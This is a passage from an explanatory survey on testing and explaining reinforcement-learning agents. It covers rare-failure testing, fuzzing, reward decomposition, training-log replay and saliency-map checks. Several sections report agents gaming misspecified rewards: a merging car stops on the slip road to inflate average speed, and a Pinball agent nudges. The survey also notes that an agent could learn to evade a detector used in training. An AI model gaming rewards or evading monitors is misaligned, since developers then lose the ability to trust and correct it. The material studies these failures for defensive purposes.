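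All these methods rely on a person's judgement. If the designers can at least define a failure, such as a collision or a fall, a program can run the agent many times and count. But the absence of failures proves little when failures are rare. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance that N random episodes all go well is (1 − p)ᴺ. The number of episodes that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

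N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the tester has a 90% chance of missing it. If 30,000 episodes pass without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, so a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could still have a failure every day.

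Even this claim holds only for conditions like those in the test, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed that random testing can miss rare failures in trained agents. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

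Their remedy is to concentrate the tests on difficult starting conditions. A neural network predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition, such as the shape of a race track. The finished agent fails too seldom to provide examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often during training. The search then draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. For the median of five agents in each task, the cost of finding one failure was:

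| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Time, random | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a race track | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. It found none in one agent, since an agent can learn to handle those conditions and still fail under others.

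Difficult tests exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues correct for them. Each failure counts with the weight

W = (probability of the starting condition in normal use) / (its probability in the test)

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, but the tester uses such tracks for half of 1,000 runs. Each failure on a hairpin then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the car crashes on five of the 500 hairpin runs and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary testing would include about ten hairpins in 1,000 runs and would probably see no crashes. With this method, the researchers estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, in 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

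The estimate is unreliable if the predictor overlooks a kind of failure. A crash on one of the other 500 runs would have a weight of 1.98 and would raise the estimate about twentyfold, but so few runs might easily include no such crash. The tester would then report one in 10,000 with too much confidence. Uesato and colleagues say their approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A fault that appears only in a highly trained agent, as the nudging did in Pinball, breaks this assumption.

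Random testing also makes it hard to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different stages of training, 36 never fell during random testing, so a tester could not rank those 36. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

### Automatic testing in 2026

Later work has borrowed fuzzing from software testing. Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs to make it misbehave. For an agent, the input is usually the starting configuration of the environment. The fuzzer runs the agent on some initial configurations, called seeds, changes them slightly, and uses the results to decide which to change next. MDPFuzz, for example, chooses seeds partly by the agent's reward and estimates how unfamiliar the resulting states are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that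 two related search methods, STARLA and Indago, need earlier test cases labelled as passed or failed.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing under the same settings. They used three agents:

| Environment | What counts as a crash | Failure rate in 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, in which a weak car must climb a hill by swinging back and forth | not at the top within 200 steps | 1.1% |
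| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground | a fall within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| CARLA, a simulator of city driving | a collision, or not at the destination within 200 steps | 7.2% |

In CARLA, each test is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles.

MDPFuzz found the most crashes because it runs many tests quickly. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early when it resembles previous ones, found more varied crashes. Random testing did better than many of the proposed methods, particularly on simple tasks. Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies often left random testing out of their comparisons.

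The failure rates help to explain this. At a failure rate of 1.1%, about 270 random tests give a 95% chance of at least one crash, and at 7.2% about 40 do. The researchers chose agents with low failure rates by the standards of this literature, but the humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues failed less than a thousandth as often as the MountainCar agent. Methods that collect many common crashes may not find rare ones.

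Retraining on these crashes made the agents more robust for most methods, with the largest gains from methods that look for variety. The researchers also used the inputs that had caused crashes to train monitors, which are programs that warn of a coming crash. The monitors were typically more than 95% accurate, even on crashes that a different fuzzer had found.

A fuzzer can also create tasks that no agent could complete. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained and very reliable agent succeeded in the same configuration. ReCCoVER, from the previous section, uses a similar comparison. This check avoids blaming an agent for failing an impossible task, but it can miss faults that both agents share. For example, if two Pong agents both follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, both will lose when a test hides the paddle, and the check will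 discard that test as impossible.

A guided search that finds no failures is also harder to interpret than a random test that finds none. The rule of 3/p applies to random episodes, but a fuzzer chooses its configurations, so 30,000 fuzzing runs without a failure don't put a limit on the failure rate in normal use. They show that this search failed to break the agent, which is more informative if the same search has broken similar agents before. None of these programs would have flagged the Pinball agent, since it never crashed.

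### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Some unwanted behaviour earns a high reward and triggers no alarm, but differs from what a sensible policy would do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built a test to detect such differences. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it is trained on (the proxy reward) but does badly on what the designers want (the true reward).

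In one environment used by Pan and colleagues, a car controlled by the agent joins a busy motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stop on the slip road. This keeps the motorway traffic moving and raises the average speed, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues found such sudden changes of behaviour, as networks grew, for four of the nine faulty rewards they tested. These changes are a problem for the method of Uesato and colleagues, because a weaker version of the agent may show no sign of what a stronger one will do.

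The researchers built the test, Polynomaly, by training 74 policies with networks of different sizes on five tasks that involved traffic or epidemic control. One researcher labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic from its true reward and dropped the ambiguous cases. A detector is given a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked, and has to identify which of the other policies are problematic without access to the true reward.

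The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities P with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½·D(P, M) + ½·D(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the second section. If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the unknown one with probability 0.8, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is about 0.01. If the unknown one brakes with probability 0.1, it is 0.37. The detector then scores a whole run by either the mean or the range (highest minus lowest) of these values.

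A brief but drastic departure from the trusted policy is easy to miss with the mean, and a constant one is easy to miss with the range. For example, if one policy differs from the trusted one by 0.01 at every step, and another matches it for 99 steps but differs by 0.37 at the hundredth, the first is more suspicious by the mean (0.01 against 0.0037) and the second by the range (0.37 against 0).

The results were mixed. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The Hellinger distance is another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

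| Task and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

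Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. For the car that stops on the slip road (the third row), both detectors that use the mean did little better than chance. The samples are also small. The epidemic task has 13 policies, 6 of them problematic, which gives only 42 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by 2.4 percentage points. Pan and colleagues present these detectors as baselines for others to improve on.

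A more basic limit is that the detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. This matters because the trusted policy performs only moderately well. The detectors also compare the policies in states that the unknown policy visits. If the trusted policy never stopped on a slip road, for example, its probabilities there may mean very little. Finally, the detectors need a policy that is already trusted for the task, and a new system may not have one.

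Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, so that training removes unwanted behaviour as well as revealing it. The agent would then be optimising against the detector, and they warn that the detector must withstand an agent that learns to evade it.

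## How is a known unwanted behaviour traced to its cause?

Spotting an unwanted behaviour, such as the car stopping on the slip road, doesn't reveal its cause. The agent may rely on a misleading input, the reward may favour the behaviour, or a few early episodes may have led the agent to avoid a better action. Before looking for the cause, the developer has to define the behaviour precisely enough for a program to work with it.

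### Turning a behaviour into a number

An unwanted behaviour usually involves more than one action but only part of the policy. *BXRL* gives the example of a music service that recommends the same song for 10% of all requests. Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, so explaining a single one would not help. An explanation of the whole policy would mostly describe good recommendations.

The paper therefore defines a behaviour measure, which is any function that gives each policy a number:

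m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of all policies, and a larger m means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. To measure needless braking, for example, a developer could collect states in which the next sign raises the speed limit and average the agent's probability of braking in them. An agent that brakes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three such states has m = 0.8.

This measure, m, depends only on what the policy does in a fixed set of states, not on whether a collision follows. The developer can compute it without running the simulator, so chance doesn't affect the result. The developer can also differentiate it, which means calculating how m would respond to a tiny change in each weight of the agent's network.

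People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. *BXRL* turns such questions into contrastive behaviours, which are differences between two probabilities:

m(π) = π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂), for one action in two states

m(π) = π(a₁ | o) − π(a₂ | o), for two actions in one state

Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.8 at a sign that raises the limit and 0.05 on an open road. The first measure is the difference, 0.75. If the agent holds its speed with probability 0.15 at that sign, the second measure, which compares braking with holding, is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. Both questions can be restated as why the measure m is high.

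The paper analyses how three existing methods could answer this question but implements none of them. One is the Shapley approach from the fourth section, which would divide m among the state features. Another, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change to a policy that brings its return to a chosen target. With a target m* for the behaviour instead, it would search for the policy π′ that minimises

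|m(π′) − m*| + k·D(π, π′)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the second section, and k sets how strongly the search penalises changes to the policy. The states where π′ differs most from π would show the developer where the behaviour could be corrected.

The third method, by Hu and colleagues, scores each training record. For each weight in the network, it multiplies the amount the record pushed that weight by the amount m rises per unit of the weight, then adds the products. Suppose a network has two weights, and m rises by 2 for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. A record that pushed both weights up by 0.5 scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it strengthened the behaviour. A record that pushed them up by 0.1 and 0.6 scores −0.4, so it weakened the behaviour. The score covers only the current round of training, so it leaves out the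 later effects of a changed policy visiting different states and learning from them.

The researchers also built HighJax, a simulator of a four-lane motorway, and trained an agent in it. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over 4 million steps. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often. To measure this, the researchers picked six states in which the agent had changed lane or accelerated and crashed two steps later, and averaged the probability of the action that led to each crash.

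The reward explains the change in this case. A car at 30 m/s earns 0.4 more per step than one at 20 m/s, so the extra reward from three fast steps exceeds the collision penalty of 1, although the car also loses its later rewards if the crash ends the drive. The researchers concluded this by examining the parts of the reward, not by applying any of the three methods to m.

The definition's weak point is that m depends on which states the developer chooses. If the developer measures overtaking by whether the agent moves left when it is 20 metres behind another car, an agent that waits until 10 metres gets a misleadingly low m. A policy may also behave arbitrarily in states it never visits, so a high m there may be unrelated to its normal driving.

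### Labelling bad decisions and fitting a tree

Sometimes an expert can recognise a bad decision without being able to write a formula for it. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, start from such judgements:

1. Record the agent's decisions and label each pair of state and action as desirable or undesirable.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label.
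3. Read the top branches of the tree to find out what the bad decisions have in common, and correct the tree if necessary.
4. Train the agent again, and reduce its reward whenever the tree classifies its decision as undesirable.

In the last step, the program multiplies a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 and divides a negative reward by the same number. If that number is 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. A reward of 0 stays at 0, so a bad decision that earns nothing goes unpunished unless the developer subtracts a fixed amount instead.

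The method was tested on three agents. The first, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data into a network. The second controls the traffic lights at a junction, and the third plays Snake, a game in which a snake grows by eating apples and must not hit a wall or itself.

| Agent | Undesirable behaviour | Pairs labelled undesirable / desirable | Reduction in the behaviour | Reward | Extra training time |
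|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Slows down although the network is almost free of delay and loss | 11,000 / 11,000 | about 60% | generally higher | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Gives green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 14,000 / 82,000 | 89.4% | higher | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | Turns away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 3,500 / 18,000 | 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

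The traffic agent also needed 30 to 40 more rounds of training when the penalty was severe. The small loss in Snake may mean that turning away from the apple is sometimes useful, for example to keep the snake's long body from blocking its way.

For Aurora, the tree was more than 99.5% accurate. One of its main branches classifies every decision to send faster as desirable. Another classifies a decision as undesirable if several recent values of the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets received) are below 1.195 and an average of three of them is below 1.2. Carmel and Katz treat these thresholds as a definition of the unwanted behaviour, one that an expert could refine.

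However, the undesirable examples were selected as periods of low delay in which all ten recent sending ratios were below 1.2, so the tree mostly recovered the rule used to label them. This shows that the procedure works, but not that it can find a rule nobody knew. A harder test would use labels from an expert who judged each decision by eye.

The tree also doesn't explain why Aurora slowed down. It describes which decisions are bad, whereas a surrogate tree like VIPER's describes how the agent decides. This difference also makes the size comparison uneven. The traffic tree had 511 nodes and VIPER's had 3,139, but VIPER's had to choose among the four light settings in every state, while the traffic tree only had to separate bad decisions from acceptable ones.

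The features given to the tree affect how easy it is to read. For the traffic lights, Carmel and Katz supplied averages over neighbouring stretches of a lane, and the top of the tree showed that bad decisions leave a full lane at red. When they used the features designed for Snake, the tree had 20 levels instead of 10 and was harder to interpret.

Retraining provides some evidence about the cause. The behaviour became rarer when its reward was reduced, so the original reward had not discouraged it enough. But a large enough penalty would suppress most behaviours, including one caused by a misleading input. An agent that brakes at every sign might learn to stop braking in the labelled cases and still ignore the speed limit on the sign.

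### Which part of the reward decided it?

A reward often adds up several aims, and a single Q-value doesn't show which of them favoured an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore had the agent learn a separate Q-value for each part of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the parts c

Suppose a car's reward has one part for progress and one for safety:

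| Action | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The agent accelerates because the gain in progress outweighs the loss in safety. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation.

A row with many parts is hard to read, so a minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If accelerating has advantages of 2 for progress, 0.8 for punctuality and 0.3 for smoothness, and disadvantages of 1.5 for safety and 0.4 for fuel, progress alone is enough, since 2 is more than the total disadvantage of 1.9. A matching set of disadvantages shows why all the chosen advantages are necessary. Here it contains only safety, the largest disadvantage.

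The designer can also use the table to find a repair. If the weight of safety is doubled and the component values stay fixed, braking is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and accelerating 5 − 5 = 0, so the agent brakes. It switches to braking once the weight exceeds about 1.33.

But the component values may change, because each one depends on everything that follows the action under the agent's policy. An agent retrained with the new weight may also drive differently later. For example, it might slow down before the next bend, which would make accelerating now less dangerous. The unweighted values might then be 2.8 and −0.8 for braking, and 4.5 and −1 for accelerating. With safety counted twice, braking is worth 1.2 and accelerating 2.5, so the retrained agent still accelerates. The decomposition explains the decision under the present reward, but the developer has to retrain the agent to learn what a different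 reward would do.

The link between component values and the policy also affects how the agent should learn those values. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each component as if the agent will next take the action that is best overall. They prove that this method learns the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. An earlier method, HRA, updates each component as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component alone.

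One comparison of the methods used Cliffworld, a small grid with treasure, gold, a monster and cliffs. In the square below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into the wall until the episode ended. Its component values predicted extra gold from every action except the one that reached the treasure.

A simplified calculation with invented distances shows how this happens. Moving up earns 15 and ends the episode. For a step into the wall, the treasure component is the value of going up next, 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The gold component is the value of instead fetching gold worth 10. This takes five more moves, so its discounted value is about 9.5. The sum of 24.35 is higher than 15, so the agent walks into the wall, even though no single route collects both amounts. It does so again on the next step for the same reason.

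In LunarLander, the researchers divided the reward into eight parts. Agents that landed safely based almost all their decisions on the shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the ground. Such an agent may therefore fail where the shaping rewards do not lead to a safe landing.

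The decomposition also showed that HRA had learned large positive values for a part of the reward that could only be negative. The researchers traced this programming problem to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. The error would probably not have been visible in a single total. These findings all come from case studies by people who know the method well, and the paper includes no test of whether other developers would find the same faults.

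### Predicting the consequences for a finished agent

Reward decomposition has to be part of the agent's training. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) produces similar explanations for a trained controller without changing it. The method runs the controller on recorded network conditions, sometimes with a different first action, and adds up each part of the reward that follows. A separate network then learns to predict these sums for any state and action.

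One controller examined with CrystalBox chooses the picture quality of a video stream. Its reward increases with quality and decreases with changes in quality and with stalling, when the video stops to load. The controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, very similar state. LIME, a widely used method that ranks input features, listed much the same features in both states and for both actions. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first state but not in the second, which explains the different choices.

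On recordings not used in training, CrystalBox's predictions had smaller errors than those of two methods that estimate the sums by simulating possible futures. CrystalBox also took less than 10 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 50 to 250 for the other methods, so an operator could use it to get warnings of long stalls while the system runs.

Patel and colleagues also looked at cases where a controller lowered the quality although conditions seemed good. With a weight of 100 on stalling, avoiding stalls was the main reason for most of these drops. With weights of 25 and 10, there were fewer drops, and stalling was less often the main reason. This experiment compares the behaviour at each weight, unlike the calculation with a doubled safety weight.

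CrystalBox predicts the consequences of an action, but this doesn't show how the controller chose it. Suppose a controller lowers video quality every evening because networks were slow in the evening in its training recordings. If lower quality also reduces stalling on a particular evening, CrystalBox will show stalling as the reason and won't reveal that the controller was responding to the time of day. A developer would need to use feature attribution or change an input to find that out.

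### Showing risk separately from the task

Some designers keep safety out of the reward and record violations, such as collisions, as a separate cost. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, explain such agents with two estimates for each state and action. One is the expected reward from the task. The other is the expected cost, which has the same form as the return but with costs c in place of rewards:

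Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ]

If a collision has a penalty of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the car has a 50% chance of colliding two steps from now, the risk is 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41.

xSRL adds these estimates to a policy graph similar to that of Topin and Veloso, with one node for each group of similar states. A developer can pick the nodes with the highest risk, force the agent to take harmful actions there and see how well it recovers. If it recovers badly, the developer can add a shield, which hands control to a separate safety policy whenever the risk of the chosen action exceeds a threshold. Each arrow in the graph then shows whether the task policy or the safety policy made most of the decisions behind it. For a shielded agent, this label identifies part of the actual mechanism, because the threshold determined which policy acted.

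In the main tests, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. When the researchers forced harmful actions at half of the high-risk states, the unprotected agent's safety fell by about 72%. An agent with a shield and a separately trained safety policy coped best.

The graphs were not very accurate. They predicted 63.4% of the unprotected agent's actions, 42.8% when it was under attack, and between 31.7% and 34.3% for three protected agents. The paper's introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as less than 33.5%, but this is true of only one of the five agents in its results. The error for the other four was between 43.1% and 62.8%.

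Shefin and colleagues also tested the explanations on 270 people, in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one type of explanation for one protected agent, and answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed:

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
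| Policy graph without these values | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (graph with the values) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The researchers conclude that the combination works best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages fit 270 answers in each cell (90 people with three questions each), so xSRL beats the plain graph by 10 answers for the protected agents and by none for the others, which could easily be chance. The paper's separate figures for the three protected agents also do not match its table. For the plain graph they are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, but the table gives 73.7%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

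Participants choosing the safer of two agents were right in 70%, 90% and 83.3% of cases with xSRL, depending on the protected agent, and in 83.3%, 90% and 80% with the plain graph. The graph seems to have helped people more than the risk values did.

### Replaying the training log without the bad experiences

All the explanations so far concern the finished agent or its reward, but an agent may also avoid an action because of one accident during training. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, test for this by recording every update the agent makes while learning, repeating the whole sequence with some updates missing or altered, and checking whether the agent's decision changes.

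Their agents store one Q-value for each action in each state. An update moves the value towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[target − Q(s, a)]

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, or just the reward if the episode has ended. The step size α is n^(−0.6) for the n-th update of a value, so it is 1 for the first update and 0.66 for the second.

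Suppose a car at a junction has a value of 30 for braking. Driving straight on has two recorded updates, first with a target of 40 and then with a target of −98, because the car gained 2 points for progress, left the road and received a penalty of 100. The researchers compare three versions of the agent:

| Version | Value of driving straight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 40 + 0.66 × (−98 − 40) ≈ −51 | Brake |
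| Accident omitted | 40 | Drive straight on |
| Accident kept, penalty removed | 40 + 0.66 × (2 − 40) ≈ 15 | Brake |

The agent brakes because of the accident, and would do so even without the penalty. Leaving the road ended the episode, so the agent missed all later rewards.

Irfan and colleagues first illustrated the method on six small problems, with one training run for each. They counted an update as a bad experience if it involved a hazard, whatever its reward.

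- In CliffWalking, the agent trained without its falls still had the initial value of 0 for walking off the cliff, compared with −109.17 for the original agent. It kept falling until time ran out. The agent that kept the falls but not the penalties still avoided the cliff on its first move.
- In GridWorld, removing the penalties made the agent choose a route across a hole.
- In FrozenLake, falling into a hole has a reward of 0, so removing the penalty changed nothing. Omitting the falls changed one decision and lowered the success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.
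- In Taxi, omitting the bad experiences changed a decision in a state that was not on the taxi's route, so the taxi drove the same way.
- In MountainCar, with an added penalty zone, both altered agents made the same first move as the original but entered the zone twice later on.
- In GeoSteering, the agent trained without its bad experiences avoided an off-target square but earned a lower return than the original.

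The main test used a car in CARLA, the driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent observed seven features, each reduced to a few levels, and chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It learned in six stages, each starting from the values learned in the one before. The last stage was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many of 40 test runs reached the goal:

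| Stage | All updates | Bad experiences omitted | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing the penalties did more damage than omitting the experiences. A bad action without its penalty still earns points for progress, so the agent may come to prefer it.

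The bad experiences made up 14% to 32% of the updates in each stage, and the researchers did not test leaving out the same number of ordinary updates. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing so much training. The last stage is also a single training run, and the researchers altered only its final 1,200 episodes.

To trace individual decisions to past experiences, they then examined 47 decisions made shortly before an altered agent failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original agent's choice if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. They found such a group for every decision, and in 46 cases the original agent then chose the same action as the failing one. A single experience was enough for 25 decisions. In one case, the original agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle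 open, because it had left the road in training episode 435. Without that accident, it would have driven straight on, but if only the penalty had been removed, it would still have braked, by a narrow margin.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences never changed a decision, but this is a weak control because, when values are stored in a table, an update to one state has little effect on others. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so accidents were not the only reason for the agent's choices. Many decisions on the full task were also easy to reverse because the two best actions were nearly tied, with a typical gap of 0.009.

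To check whether the decisions mattered, the researchers let a failing agent drive up to the chosen moment and then gave control to the original agent. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. In the other six, it took over too late to keep the car on the road. It reached the goal in none of the runs where the experiences behind the decision were missing.

The replay shows what the agent learned from a fixed record, but not what would have happened without the accident, because the agent would then have explored other states and produced a different record.

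The method also works only for tabular agents, which store a value for every state and action. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so each update can affect every decision. Finding the exact effect of one group of experiences would mean repeating the training, so developers of neural network agents have to rely on estimates, such as the gradient scores of Hu and colleagues.

Methods that estimate which training examples caused a behaviour can mislead. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a known behaviour in a small language model, then tested whether such methods could find the training examples responsible. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. One signal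 did hold in all three runs, but a high score may often mean only that a step changed the model a lot.

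## How can one check that an explanation is true of the agent?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determines the agent's output, and plausible if it agrees with what a person would expect. For example, the driving agent from the first section brakes near any sign. On a road where every sign lowers the speed limit, "it braked because the limit was about to fall" is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation is "it braked because it was near a sign", which few drivers would expect.

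People can find a sensible reason for almost any result. Beechey and colleagues found one for the results they got for the taxi's two coordinates after accidentally swapping them. An explanation that looks wrong can also be right. In Pinball, the heat maps did not highlight the flippers, but they led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the agent's real method.

Asking experts whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André) makes this point about the test that compared SARFA's scores with the chess pieces strong players had marked. If the program had chosen a move for a reason that no player noticed, a faithful saliency map would have scored badly.

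### What readers add to a heat map

The debate about saliency maps for agents began with *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a survey of 90 papers that found 46 claims, in 11 of them, based on saliency maps. In all 46, the bright regions were treated as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

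One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could disprove this, because nobody has defined what "misunderstanding" would mean for the network.

A saliency map contains only bright and dark pixels. The reader adds the names of the objects, the agent's purpose and the link between them. People learn games by thinking about objects and what they do, so they easily assume that a network does the same.

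Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim about a saliency map in the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this concept, which results in this behaviour". One can then test the claim by moving an object, because the bright region of the map should follow it if the agent has learned the concept.

To test such predictions, they used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the positions of objects. The game draws the changed scene itself, whereas blurring pixels can produce an image the game would never show. They trained agents on two games and tested three claims with gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps.

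In Breakout, agents are known for digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it. In one frame the tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less bright on the left and brighter on the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not reproduce the original pattern either. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general failed, though it might still respond to tunnels in one part of the screen.

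In the game Amidar, the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to choose its route. To test this, the researchers reset the score to 0 at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly marked the score as affecting the agent, but it did not show how, or which changes would reduce the reward most.

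**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies near the player seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no real link between distance and brightness for most of the five enemies. One enemy did tend to be brighter when closer, with a correlation of −0.275. Another correlation is printed as −0.298, but this is probably a misprint for −0.03, because its p-value is 0.35. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance probably did not affect brightness even for the enemy with the −0.275 correlation.

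Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but cannot explain its behaviour without experiments like these.

### Testing the map itself

Huber and colleagues reply that Atrey and colleagues still formed and checked their hypotheses by manually inspecting maps. This makes it hard to compare many methods on many states.

Moving the bricks tests the conclusion a reader drew from the map. Even if that conclusion is false, the map may still be faithful, because the network may respond more strongly to a tunnel on the right. Testing the map itself requires comparing it with the network.

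One way to test a saliency map is the sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change considerably. If it stays much the same, it mostly depicts the image.

Huber and colleagues ran this check on five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. The maps from LIME, the feature-ranking method from the previous section, kept very similar outlines after the weights were randomised, probably because LIME colours whole segments of the image, whose edges do not depend on the agent. Randomising the output layer's weights changed the maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues less than those from simple occlusion. To find out why, Huber and colleagues built one version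 of the blur method that blacks out each region instead of blurring it, and another that calculates each pixel's importance differently.

SHAP gave different rankings for the barely trained compressor agent and the finished one. This is encouraging but does not prove either ranking correct, because a sanity check can show that a method is unreliable but not that it is right.

For a stricter test, Huber and colleagues used an insertion metric. They hid the whole screen and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest. After each step they recorded the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. This output rises quickly if the map ranks the pixels that most influence that choice first.

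The quality of the methods differed considerably depending on whether the researchers measured the Q-value or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. A Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is. Rain that lowers every Q-value equally, as in the lorry example from the second section, therefore matters for the Q-value but not for the advantage.

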